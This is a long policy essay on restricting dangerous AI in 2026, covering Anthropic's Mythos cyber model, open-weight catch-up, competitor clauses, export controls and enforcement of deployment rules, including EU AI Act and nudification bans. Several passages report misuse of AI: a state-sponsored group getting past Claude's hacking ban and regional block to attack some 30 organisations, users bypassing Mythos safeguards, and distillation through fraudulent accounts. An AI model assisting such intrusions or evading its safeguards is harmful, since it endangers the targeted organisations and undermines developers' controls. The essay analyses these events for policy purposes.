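Some of Anthropic's products were harder to replace. In April 2026, while the company was suing the government, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was strong at cybersecurity. Senior White House officials were also discussing how to work with the company on the model. A company's refusal matters more when rivals have nothing comparable, but in AI such a lead may last only months.

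The refusal informed the public. The two sides had been negotiating in private since autumn 2025, and the dispute brought their positions into the news and then into court records. If Anthropic had quietly signed, OpenAI might not have published its terms so soon, or at all. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. The downloads show that people noticed the dispute, but not what they thought about surveillance or weapons. The attention has not yet led to the law that EFF wants.

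The effect on rivals is harder to judge. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", so Anthropic did not persuade its main competitor to reject the department's basic demand. But OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms three days after the blacklisting, while critics were comparing the two companies. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The department probably would not have reopened a signed contract so quickly without that pressure. OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, but it isn't known whether Google or xAI got them.

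The punishment may make rivals more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Other companies could see that Anthropic lost its Pentagon business and spent months in court. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic says the appeals court's ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The claim is plausible, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it. A company with less money, or one that depends more on government contracts, might accept terms it would otherwise have refused.

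## Can limits on dangerous AI capabilities outlast the arrival of rival models?

Anthropic's limits on military use mattered only while the Pentagon used Claude. Similarly, limits on a dangerous capability lose most of their effect once somebody else releases a model that can do the same things. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. That same month, OpenAI had a model that did about as well on one important hacking test. By November, anyone could download a model that was probably as good. Such limits are temporary, but a few months may be enough if defenders use that time to fix the flaws the model can find.

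### How a developer limits a capability

A company that has built a model with a dangerous ability can limit its use in at least four ways:

- It can withhold the model from everyone outside the company.
- It can admit only users it has vetted.
- It can release the model but refuse some requests, often with a classifier, a separate program that blocks requests or answers that look dangerous.
- It can turn away customers in certain countries.

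All four depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. A developer that publishes the weights (the model's trained parameters) can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

A developer can still weaken a dangerous ability before it publishes the weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

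V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could also recover about half of what Moonshot had removed by downloading it.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's account of the programme, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

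Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's biggest concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and combine them into a complete break-in, rather than its ability to find flaws. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block such attacks. Such safeguards are hard to build because a security team testing its own network may ask for much the same help as a criminal.

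Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suggest that AI companies' warnings about their own models can serve as publicity in a race for investment. That is a fair suspicion about any company that calls its product too powerful to sell, but tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support Anthropic's account of what the model could do. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

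Anthropic always meant to widen access. In June it gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it opened a programme with three levels of access that lets vetted security professionals use its strongest models with fewer requests blocked.

### How soon did others catch up?

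AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have run the test on both closed and open-weight models.

| Model | Weights | Released or announced | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | Average steps completed |
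|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 3 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |

On this test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview almost immediately, which shows that a company can't count on other leading developers being far behind. Anthropic then improved its model, and AISI found that a newer version took over the network in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 may also have been weaker at other kinds of hacking, so Anthropic's restriction may still have been useful at the end of April.

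Open-weight models took longer. Kimi K3's average in July was close to that of Opus 4.6, which had come out five months earlier. In a separate test of building attacks from known flaws, CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

Kimi K3.1 Pro closed most of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and AISI confirms that they came out that month. If Mythos 5 was at least as good as Mythos Preview, which seems likely, an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview about seven months after Anthropic announced it. Kimi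 K3 still fell short in July, so the lag was probably between three and a half and seven months.

By then, closed models had become more capable. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a harder network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike "The Last Ones", that network had no deliberately planted way in. A new limit on what those two models can do would start a new race with open-weight developers.

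### Recent estimates of the lag

Researchers usually measure the capability lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In December, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

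The research group Epoch AI got a similar result in October. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the group's hacking index, scored about as well as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open-weight models seem to lag the leading closed models by less overall than they do in cyberattack capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that the overall lag has averaged four months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Someone planning for cyberattacks may therefore have more time than a general estimate suggests.

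### Can defenders finish in time?

Suppose defenders need four months to fix the flaws a new model can find. The developer gives them the model on the first day and keeps it from everyone else.

- If an equally capable model becomes freely available after seven months, the defenders finish with three months to spare.
- If it becomes available after three months, the limit falls one month short.

A limit can still be useful if it ends before defenders have fixed every flaw. If they work at a steady pace and need four months, a three-month limit gives them time to fix three-quarters of the flaws. Attackers can then use the rest for up to a month. How much damage they do depends on whether the defenders fixed the worst flaws first.

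In practice, defenders start at different times. Some of Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, which gave them more than seven months before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The organisations that joined in June had about five months. Most hospitals and small businesses never had the model and had to wait for fixes from their software suppliers.

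Fixing flaws has also been slower than finding them. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and Anthropic wrote in June that checking, reporting and repairing them was now the bottleneck. The work was still going on in October, when so many critical flaws became public that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working", because more people were trying to repair the internet. That may be right, but the strain also suggests that four months would have been too short for many organisations.

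A published security fix protects users only once they install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders should therefore count the months until users have the fix, even though programmers may have finished it much earlier.

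When an open-weight model catches up, defenders can use it too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Papadatos's point seems stronger for the first months after a release, when many organisations have not yet installed the fixes, but Delangue's may be stronger once defensive tools have spread.

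### Why the lag is uncertain in advance

A developer has to decide how to release a model before anyone knows when rivals will match it. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Moonshot had one in about five months. Anthropic's estimate was not far off, but a defender who had planned on twelve months would have had less than half that time to prepare.

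Past lags between closed and open-weight models are a poor guide to future ones when progress comes in jumps. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months by comparing open-weight models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before the big jump in April. It warned that this figure was not a forecast of how soon open-weight models would repeat that jump.

Whether limits can outlast the arrival of rival models also depends on what counts as matching the restricted model. In July, Kimi K3 could take over AISI's simulated network once in ten attempts, but it never completed the most serious kind of attack on browser software. The limits would therefore have protected a bank worried about network intruders for less time than a company that makes browsers. The level rivals must match can also rise, since Anthropic doubled Mythos Preview's success rate on "The Last Ones" with a later version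 of the same model.

Rivals can shorten the lag by distilling the restricted model, which means training their own model on its answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same skills independently. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If distillation explains part of Moonshot's progress, keeping a model away from the public might lengthen the lag, because rivals would have fewer of its answers to copy. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how much it gained this way, if anything.

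Defenders would be sensible to plan for the shortest estimated lag. Estimates range from four to seven months, so defenders who need four months may have no margin, even if the average lag is longer.

Attackers may also use the capability more once it is freely available, because using it can cost less. When AISI compared models on tasks that both could reliably solve, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the cheaper model.

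### Competitor clauses

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities they consider dangerous and which safeguards they plan to use. A competitor clause in such a framework lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival goes without them.

OpenAI's clause is the most specific. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stricter than the rival's.

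Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. This gives Anthropic more freedom than a competitor clause, because it can decline to be the only company adopting a recommended measure, even if no rival has released anything.

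Google DeepMind's wording is looser than OpenAI's. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what others do. This wording does not require a particular release by a rival or a public announcement before the company changes course.

The case for these clauses is that a safeguard does little good once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If a criminal can download a model that breaks into company networks, Anthropic's refusal to help him with the same attack may only lead him to use that model. Refusing such requests still hinders security teams. A company that keeps costly safeguards might also lose customers to a less careful rival, which could reduce its influence over the industry.

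This argument is weaker if the rival's model is harder to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few people could run it on their own computers. Some attackers will pay another company to run it, but others may lack the money or skill to set it up. A popular chatbot that dropped its safeguards could still help them.

Companies can also use each release to justify the next. Suppose a company releases a model that raises the total risk by 5% and calls the increase small. A second company measures its model against the new total and adds another 5%. After ten such releases, the total risk is about 63% higher, although no single release added more than 5%. Companies could avoid this by measuring each release against a fixed starting point, but none of the three frameworks clearly requires that.

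OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than its rival should slow this process. If every company promised the same, none could respond to a rival by setting an even weaker standard for the next company. But the promise concerns only safeguards, and a more capable model with slightly better safeguards could still do more damage than the rival's model.

A company should read such a clause narrowly. OpenAI could reasonably argue for relaxing safeguards on hacking tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, can already do, but not on attacks that GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out and Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot. Outside tests like AISI's are especially useful because the company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether the two systems are comparable.

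### The export controls of June 2026

Governments can also limit access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving access to its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including those living and working legally in the United States. According to reports cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, officials acted because somebody had found a way past the safeguards, exposing the models' full hacking ability.

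Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off the models for everyone. Government users in allied countries and businesses that had built the models into their daily work lost access without warning. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable, the more widely used model, returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with tighter safeguards.

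Legal commentators called this the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier US controls had covered chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration also issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main obligations took effect. The department needed no new law for the June order because the older export control laws were still in force.

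The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, warned in July that improvised American controls could help China. A foreign company that suddenly loses access to an American model has a reason to prefer one it can download and keep, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after Fable returned.

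Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of GPS. The United States could deny other countries the signal in a crisis, which helped persuade allies as well as rivals to build their own satellite navigation systems. They also point out that Chinese models are not a perfectly safe alternative, since China could stop its companies from publishing future versions. A customer could keep running the version it had downloaded, but it would gradually become outdated.

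The criticism is plausible, but nobody has published a count of customers who switched to Chinese models because of the order. Many had other reasons to switch, such as price. The order may also have done some good, because Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards before foreign users got it back.

A bigger weakness was that the order bound only one company, even though GPT-5.5 had done as well as the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's network test. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading US developers have since let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. The White House also set up a voluntary review of the hacking risks of certain closed models, but the review reportedly does not cover open-weight models. American closed models therefore get more scrutiny than open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

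### Access from blocked regions

AI companies also set their own regional limits. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. These limits stop most ordinary business customers, who need invoices, support and a contract. They are less effective against people willing to lie about who they are.

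In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic already barred users in China and prohibited everyone from using Claude for hacking, but the group got past both limits until Anthropic noticed.

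Unauthorised access can also happen on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. If Anthropic is right, its regional block failed to stop some of the rivals it most wanted to keep out.

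The usual penalty is a closed account. Anthropic can also share what it learns with other companies and the government, but it has little power to punish a user in China. Closing accounts is still worthwhile because users have to get another one each time Anthropic detects them. Italians who got around the ChatGPT block with a VPN, by contrast, had to set it up only once.

### Use terms in open-weight licences

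A developer that publishes its weights can still attach a licence that forbids some uses, but the terms vary widely. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that puts almost no limits on use. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 mainly protected the company's commercial interests, requiring very large products to display the model's name.

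Meta's licences for its Llama models go further and forbid military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it could not take the model back or see what the researchers did with it. Days later, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. A developer can therefore make exceptions to its restrictions whenever it likes, but has much more trouble enforcing them.

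Licences probably work best on established companies, which have lawyers and money to lose in a lawsuit. A bank that wants to use an open-weight model will usually read and follow its terms. A criminal who uses the same model to hack the bank already risks prison, so breaching the licence adds almost no risk.

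## How can restrictions on deploying AI be enforced without controlling who makes it?

A developer's limits on a dangerous model tend to last only until a rival releases one as good, whereas a rule that binds users applies whichever model they use. But to enforce that rule, a regulator needs ways to see what users do and to deter them from breaking it.

Regulators can enforce restrictions through the organisations that deploy AI, their contractors, employees who report what they see, and intermediaries such as app stores and payment companies. This can work on organisations that keep records and have something to lose, but it barely affects a person who runs an open-weight model at home.

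### Logs and fines for deployers

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or searches recorded footage for a face. *Article 26*, as published online by the European Commission, requires deployers to have trained people oversee the system and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logging duty covers only logs the deployer controls. A supplier that runs the system on its own servers may hold the logs instead, so a careful deployer would ask for copies in the contract.

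Police who search recorded footage for a suspect must also get approval from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours, note each use in the case file and report their use every year. They don't need approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if the search rests on objective facts linked to the crime, but they must still record and report the search. This exception is wide, since most of the known face searches in San Francisco and Austin were attempts to identify an unknown suspect.

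Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to postpone them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Ban on nudification apps | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
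| Deployer duties for hiring, policing and similar uses | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Deployer duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Systems already on the market when the duties start, and new copies of them, are exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore use hiring software from 2027 for years without having to keep its logs. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems have not changed.

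The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). The office can demand documents and access to models, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

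The AI Office mainly supervises companies that build AI systems on their own models, so most deployers will never deal with it. An employer or police force that uses somebody else's product answers to a national authority. Member states had to name those authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission listed contact points for only eight of the 27, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents while campaigners called for full enforcement. No fine for a prohibited use seems to be public yet.

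### Passing limits down to contractors

A flow-down clause requires a contractor to put the customer's limits into its own contracts with subcontractors. For example, US defence contractors that handle sensitive information must follow certain cybersecurity rules and pass them on to any subcontractor that handles the same information. European data protection law similarly requires a company that processes personal data for a client to bind its subcontractors to the same duties, and the company remains liable to the client if they fail to meet them.

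These clauses have a better enforcement record than most rules on AI. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that lies about meeting its terms can owe three times the government's losses. In 2022 Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity. A former cybersecurity director at the company, who had brought the case, received $2.61 million of the settlement.

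A city could use the same method for AI. Its contracts could forbid a supplier to run face searches for the police, and require it to log what it does run and impose the same terms on subcontractors. The wording matters because a limit on a supplier can fail to reach its subcontractors. In 2020 the US government barred its contractors from using certain Chinese telecoms equipment, including Huawei's, but the standard clause required them to leave that ban on use out of their subcontracts.

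A flow-down clause works only if there is a contract to put it in, and New Orleans had no contract with Project NOLA. So an agency also needs a rule against using results from anyone who has not signed a contract containing the clause.

### What insiders can report

An auditor reading a log may not be able to tell that an officer entered a false reason for a search, but a colleague at the next desk might. Two US state laws are meant to get this kind of inside knowledge out of AI companies.

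California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on the most serious risks at frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

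New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act has no enforcement record yet, and no penalty under California's law seems to be public.

A regulator could learn from these reports what the newest models can do and how they go wrong. But the laws bind developers, not the hospitals, employers and police forces that use the models, and the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. If a police department used a chatbot to identify protesters, neither the department nor the chatbot's developer would have to report it.

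California's Labor Code protects employees, including city employees, who report a breach of a local rule. An analyst who reported a forbidden face search in San Francisco should be protected from retaliation. Insiders have already helped expose such searches, since some of MacMillan's material on Austin came from confidential sources. However, the city bans offer whistleblowers no reward, whereas the Aerojet case made its whistleblower rich.

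### The EU's ban on nudification apps

A nudification app turns an ordinary photo of a person into a realistic fake nude. These apps are a useful test of whether restrictions can be enforced through intermediaries, because almost nobody defends the apps and officials have tried nearly every kind of pressure on the businesses they rely on.

The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It restricts both the supply and use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system meant for making such images, or a general image tool that predictably makes them because the provider failed to build in reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose, so a photographer whose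 editing software produces such an image by accident does not. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The fine may be too small for the companies that matter most. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that the limit for a small company is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, not the higher. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million a year would risk at most €70,000, less than four weeks' turnover. National criminal law can add penalties, but only if the authorities can find the operator.

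### San Francisco's lawsuit against nudification sites

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of some of the world's most visited nudification sites. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

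MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025) reports that one operator, Briver, agreed in June 2025 to a $100,000 penalty and a permanent court order against running such sites. The San Francisco City Attorney announced that ten sites were by then offline or no longer accessible in California. Indicator, a publication about online deception, later counted two settlements and 11 closures in a suit against the operators of 22 nudifiers.

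These are real results for one city's lawyers, but "no longer accessible in California" may only mean that a site blocks visitors from California. People in other states could still use such a site, and Californians could reach it through a VPN, as Italians reached ChatGPT in 2023. Chiu told Indicator that "we need more people to take responsibility".

### Pressure on app stores, hosts, advertisers and payment firms

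Chiu's office traced the operators of the first ten sites partly by contacting the companies that provided the sites' search listings or payments, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. Since January 2026, California law has made a company liable if it knowingly keeps serving a deepfake pornography site after officials have warned it. A payment company has far more to lose from such a claim than an anonymous site operator does.

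App stores have removed many nudification apps but still carried some months later. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens in Apple's and Google's stores, and both companies took many of them down. In July, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026), eight in Apple's store and five in Google's (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026).

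Ads returned in much the same way. In June 2025, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI apps, saying the company had kept placing ads on Facebook and Instagram after Meta removed earlier ones.

Losing a host can do more damage. Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known site for sharing fake pornography of real people, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off and it lost data, and it said it would not return. Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, seems to have reached a similar conclusion. After his office seized the domains of 12 deepfake sites in September 2026, he called the people who host the content "a very consequential place" to start (Lane, 2026, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*).

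*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) reports that the seized sites had used images of about 1,200 people. The investigation began with a single complaint, and prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced the seizures. A seizure takes away a site's address, so an operator who remains free can register another. District Attorney Bragg acknowledged that many more sites were still running.

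### Has the use of nudification apps fallen?

Nobody seems to have published a count of visits to nudification sites before and after these measures. The closest thing is an audit, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), which searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found 50 members, 46 of them women, who appeared in deepfake pornography or whose names the sites used to attract visitors. Fake images of eight members were online. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification app beside a politician's portrait or biography.

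Search results for 26 members still pointed to domains that no longer existed, some because authorities had seized them. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to automatically remove every result for a seized domain. They also want duties for app stores, hosts, payment firms and domain registrars, because most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites that the EU's strictest platform rules do not cover. The audit came out in October, before the ban took effect, and counted pages rather than uses, so it cannot show whether the ban works.

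The number of sites closed is a poor measure of how much total use has changed. Suppose the 11 sites closed in San Francisco's suit had received 100 million of the original 200 million visits. If 60 million of those visits moved to other sites, the total would fall by only 20%. If the operators reopened under new names and kept their customers, the total might not fall at all.

### A draft rule on identifying protesters

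Nudification apps have anonymous operators and millions of users. A well-written rule should work better on a public agency, which has a known address, a budget and staff whom a regulator can question. Suppose a city forbids its police to use AI to identify protesters. After a large march, a company that already stores the department's video offers it a list of 300 people whose faces the company has matched. The following draft rule is meant to cover that offer and the usual ways around a ban.

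| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Actor | This rule binds the department, its staff and anyone working for it, on any device or account. |
| Tool | They may not use software to work out who took part in a protest, whether from faces, voices, vehicles, phones or social media. A judge may approve a search for one suspect in a specific violent crime. |
| Derived information | They may not share or act on a result from such software without a judge's approval, whoever ran it and whether or not anyone asked for it. |
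| Requests | They may not ask for, pay for or sign up to receive such a result. Any protest image they send out must ask recipients not to run a search on it. |
| Contractors | A contractor may not run such searches for the department or offer it the results. It must log every search it runs for the department and put these terms in its subcontracts. |
| Logging | Anyone who receives a result must pass it within two working days to an inspector outside the department, who records the sender and seals the result. Everyone must keep their logs for three years. |
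| Disclosure | The inspector tells each person named in a result, unless a judge allows a delay, and publishes yearly totals for each sender. Prosecutors must tell a defendant about any result that concerns them. |
| Penalty | The department pays $5,000 to each person whose result it requested or used. A contractor that breaks the rule loses its contract and may not bid for two years. Staff who knowingly break it face suspension or dismissal. |

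Some of these choices respond to failures elsewhere. The AI Act requires at least six months of logs, which would not have been enough in *People v. Zuhdi A.*, where the judge ruled a year after the fire marshal's search. The inspector seals results rather than deleting them, because a defendant may need to see how police got a name. The draft requires a judge's approval even for a first identification, which the AI Act exempts. Unlike San Francisco's ordinance, it does not give the department a period in which to correct a breach and avoid the penalty.

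The company's offer would break the draft rule even if no officer had asked for it. The department could cancel the contract, which is probably worth far more to the company than the list. An officer who opened the attachment would have to send it to the inspector and could not look for anybody on it.

### Testing the draft against the four routes

Asking a neighbouring police force to run the search would break the rule, even if the neighbour could lawfully run it. The notice on each image would also make it harder for the department to send out a bulletin and wait for a match. But a phone call between two officers would leave no record, so the inspector would need the neighbour's logs or a witness to prove the request was made.

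The draft deals well with private suppliers that have a contract. A supplier without one, such as Project NOLA, could still run its own cameras, but officers could not sign up for its alerts or send it photos. The department could not get around the rule by changing suppliers, because the rule covers any software, or by sending the footage abroad, because it also covers the results.

The remaining way around the restriction is through results that officers receive without asking, because no rule can make an officer forget a name. The officer could later claim to have recognised the person in the video, or watch that person's social media until another reason to investigate turned up. The city could make this harder by requiring the department to show an independent source whenever it investigates someone named in a sealed result, which would catch careless officers and probably some careful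 ones.

The rule also leaves the county sheriff free to identify and arrest marchers, and the city would need the state's help to prevent that.

### Organisations and people at home

Organisations are easier to police partly because they tend to repeat a forbidden use. Suppose an inspector checks one case in ten at random and spots a forbidden result in half of the checked cases that contain one. Each forbidden use then has a 5% chance of discovery. A detective who does it 20 times has about a 64% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a department that does it 100 times is almost certain to be caught. Each discovery also puts something at risk, such as a contract, a prosecution or a career.

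When a person downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, no inspector or contractor is involved and there is no payment record. App stores and hosts can make the model harder to find, but they have no role once the person has a copy.

The EU's new ban does not apply to most of these people, because the AI Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate does not break the ban, so criminal law has to deal with that case. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize creating and publishing such images without consent, but it does not require them to punish someone who never shares the image.

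Private users are often caught because they share what they make. A victim or a teacher sees the image and reports it, and the police can then search the phone it came from. Tracing an image to the tool that made it is harder because, according to San Francisco's lawyers, the images carry no mark that identifies the site. AI companies in the EU must now put machine-readable marks on generated images, but someone who controls the model can usually leave them out. A private user who searches for protesters' names and doesn't share the list may never be noticed.

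### Costs to lawful users

Most organisations that would have to keep logs and train staff were never going to misuse AI. The European Union conceded in its amendment that the AI Act's compliance burden was "heavier than expected", and it softened a duty to train staff in AI, which had burdened smaller companies most. Ball would replace much of this paperwork with measurable standards, such as a maximum error rate for a bank's loan decisions. That could be cheaper for lawful users, but it is poorly suited to a ban on identifying protesters, since the ban is meant to prevent anyone from making an accurate list of them.

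Enforcement can also threaten privacy. Under the draft rule, the inspector's sealed files would amount to a list of people who went to protests, which a hacker might steal or the federal government might subpoena. The city could reduce that risk by encrypting the names and deleting them after three years, but then a defendant whose case came up later could not check them. The logs of ordinary searches pose a smaller risk of the same kind.

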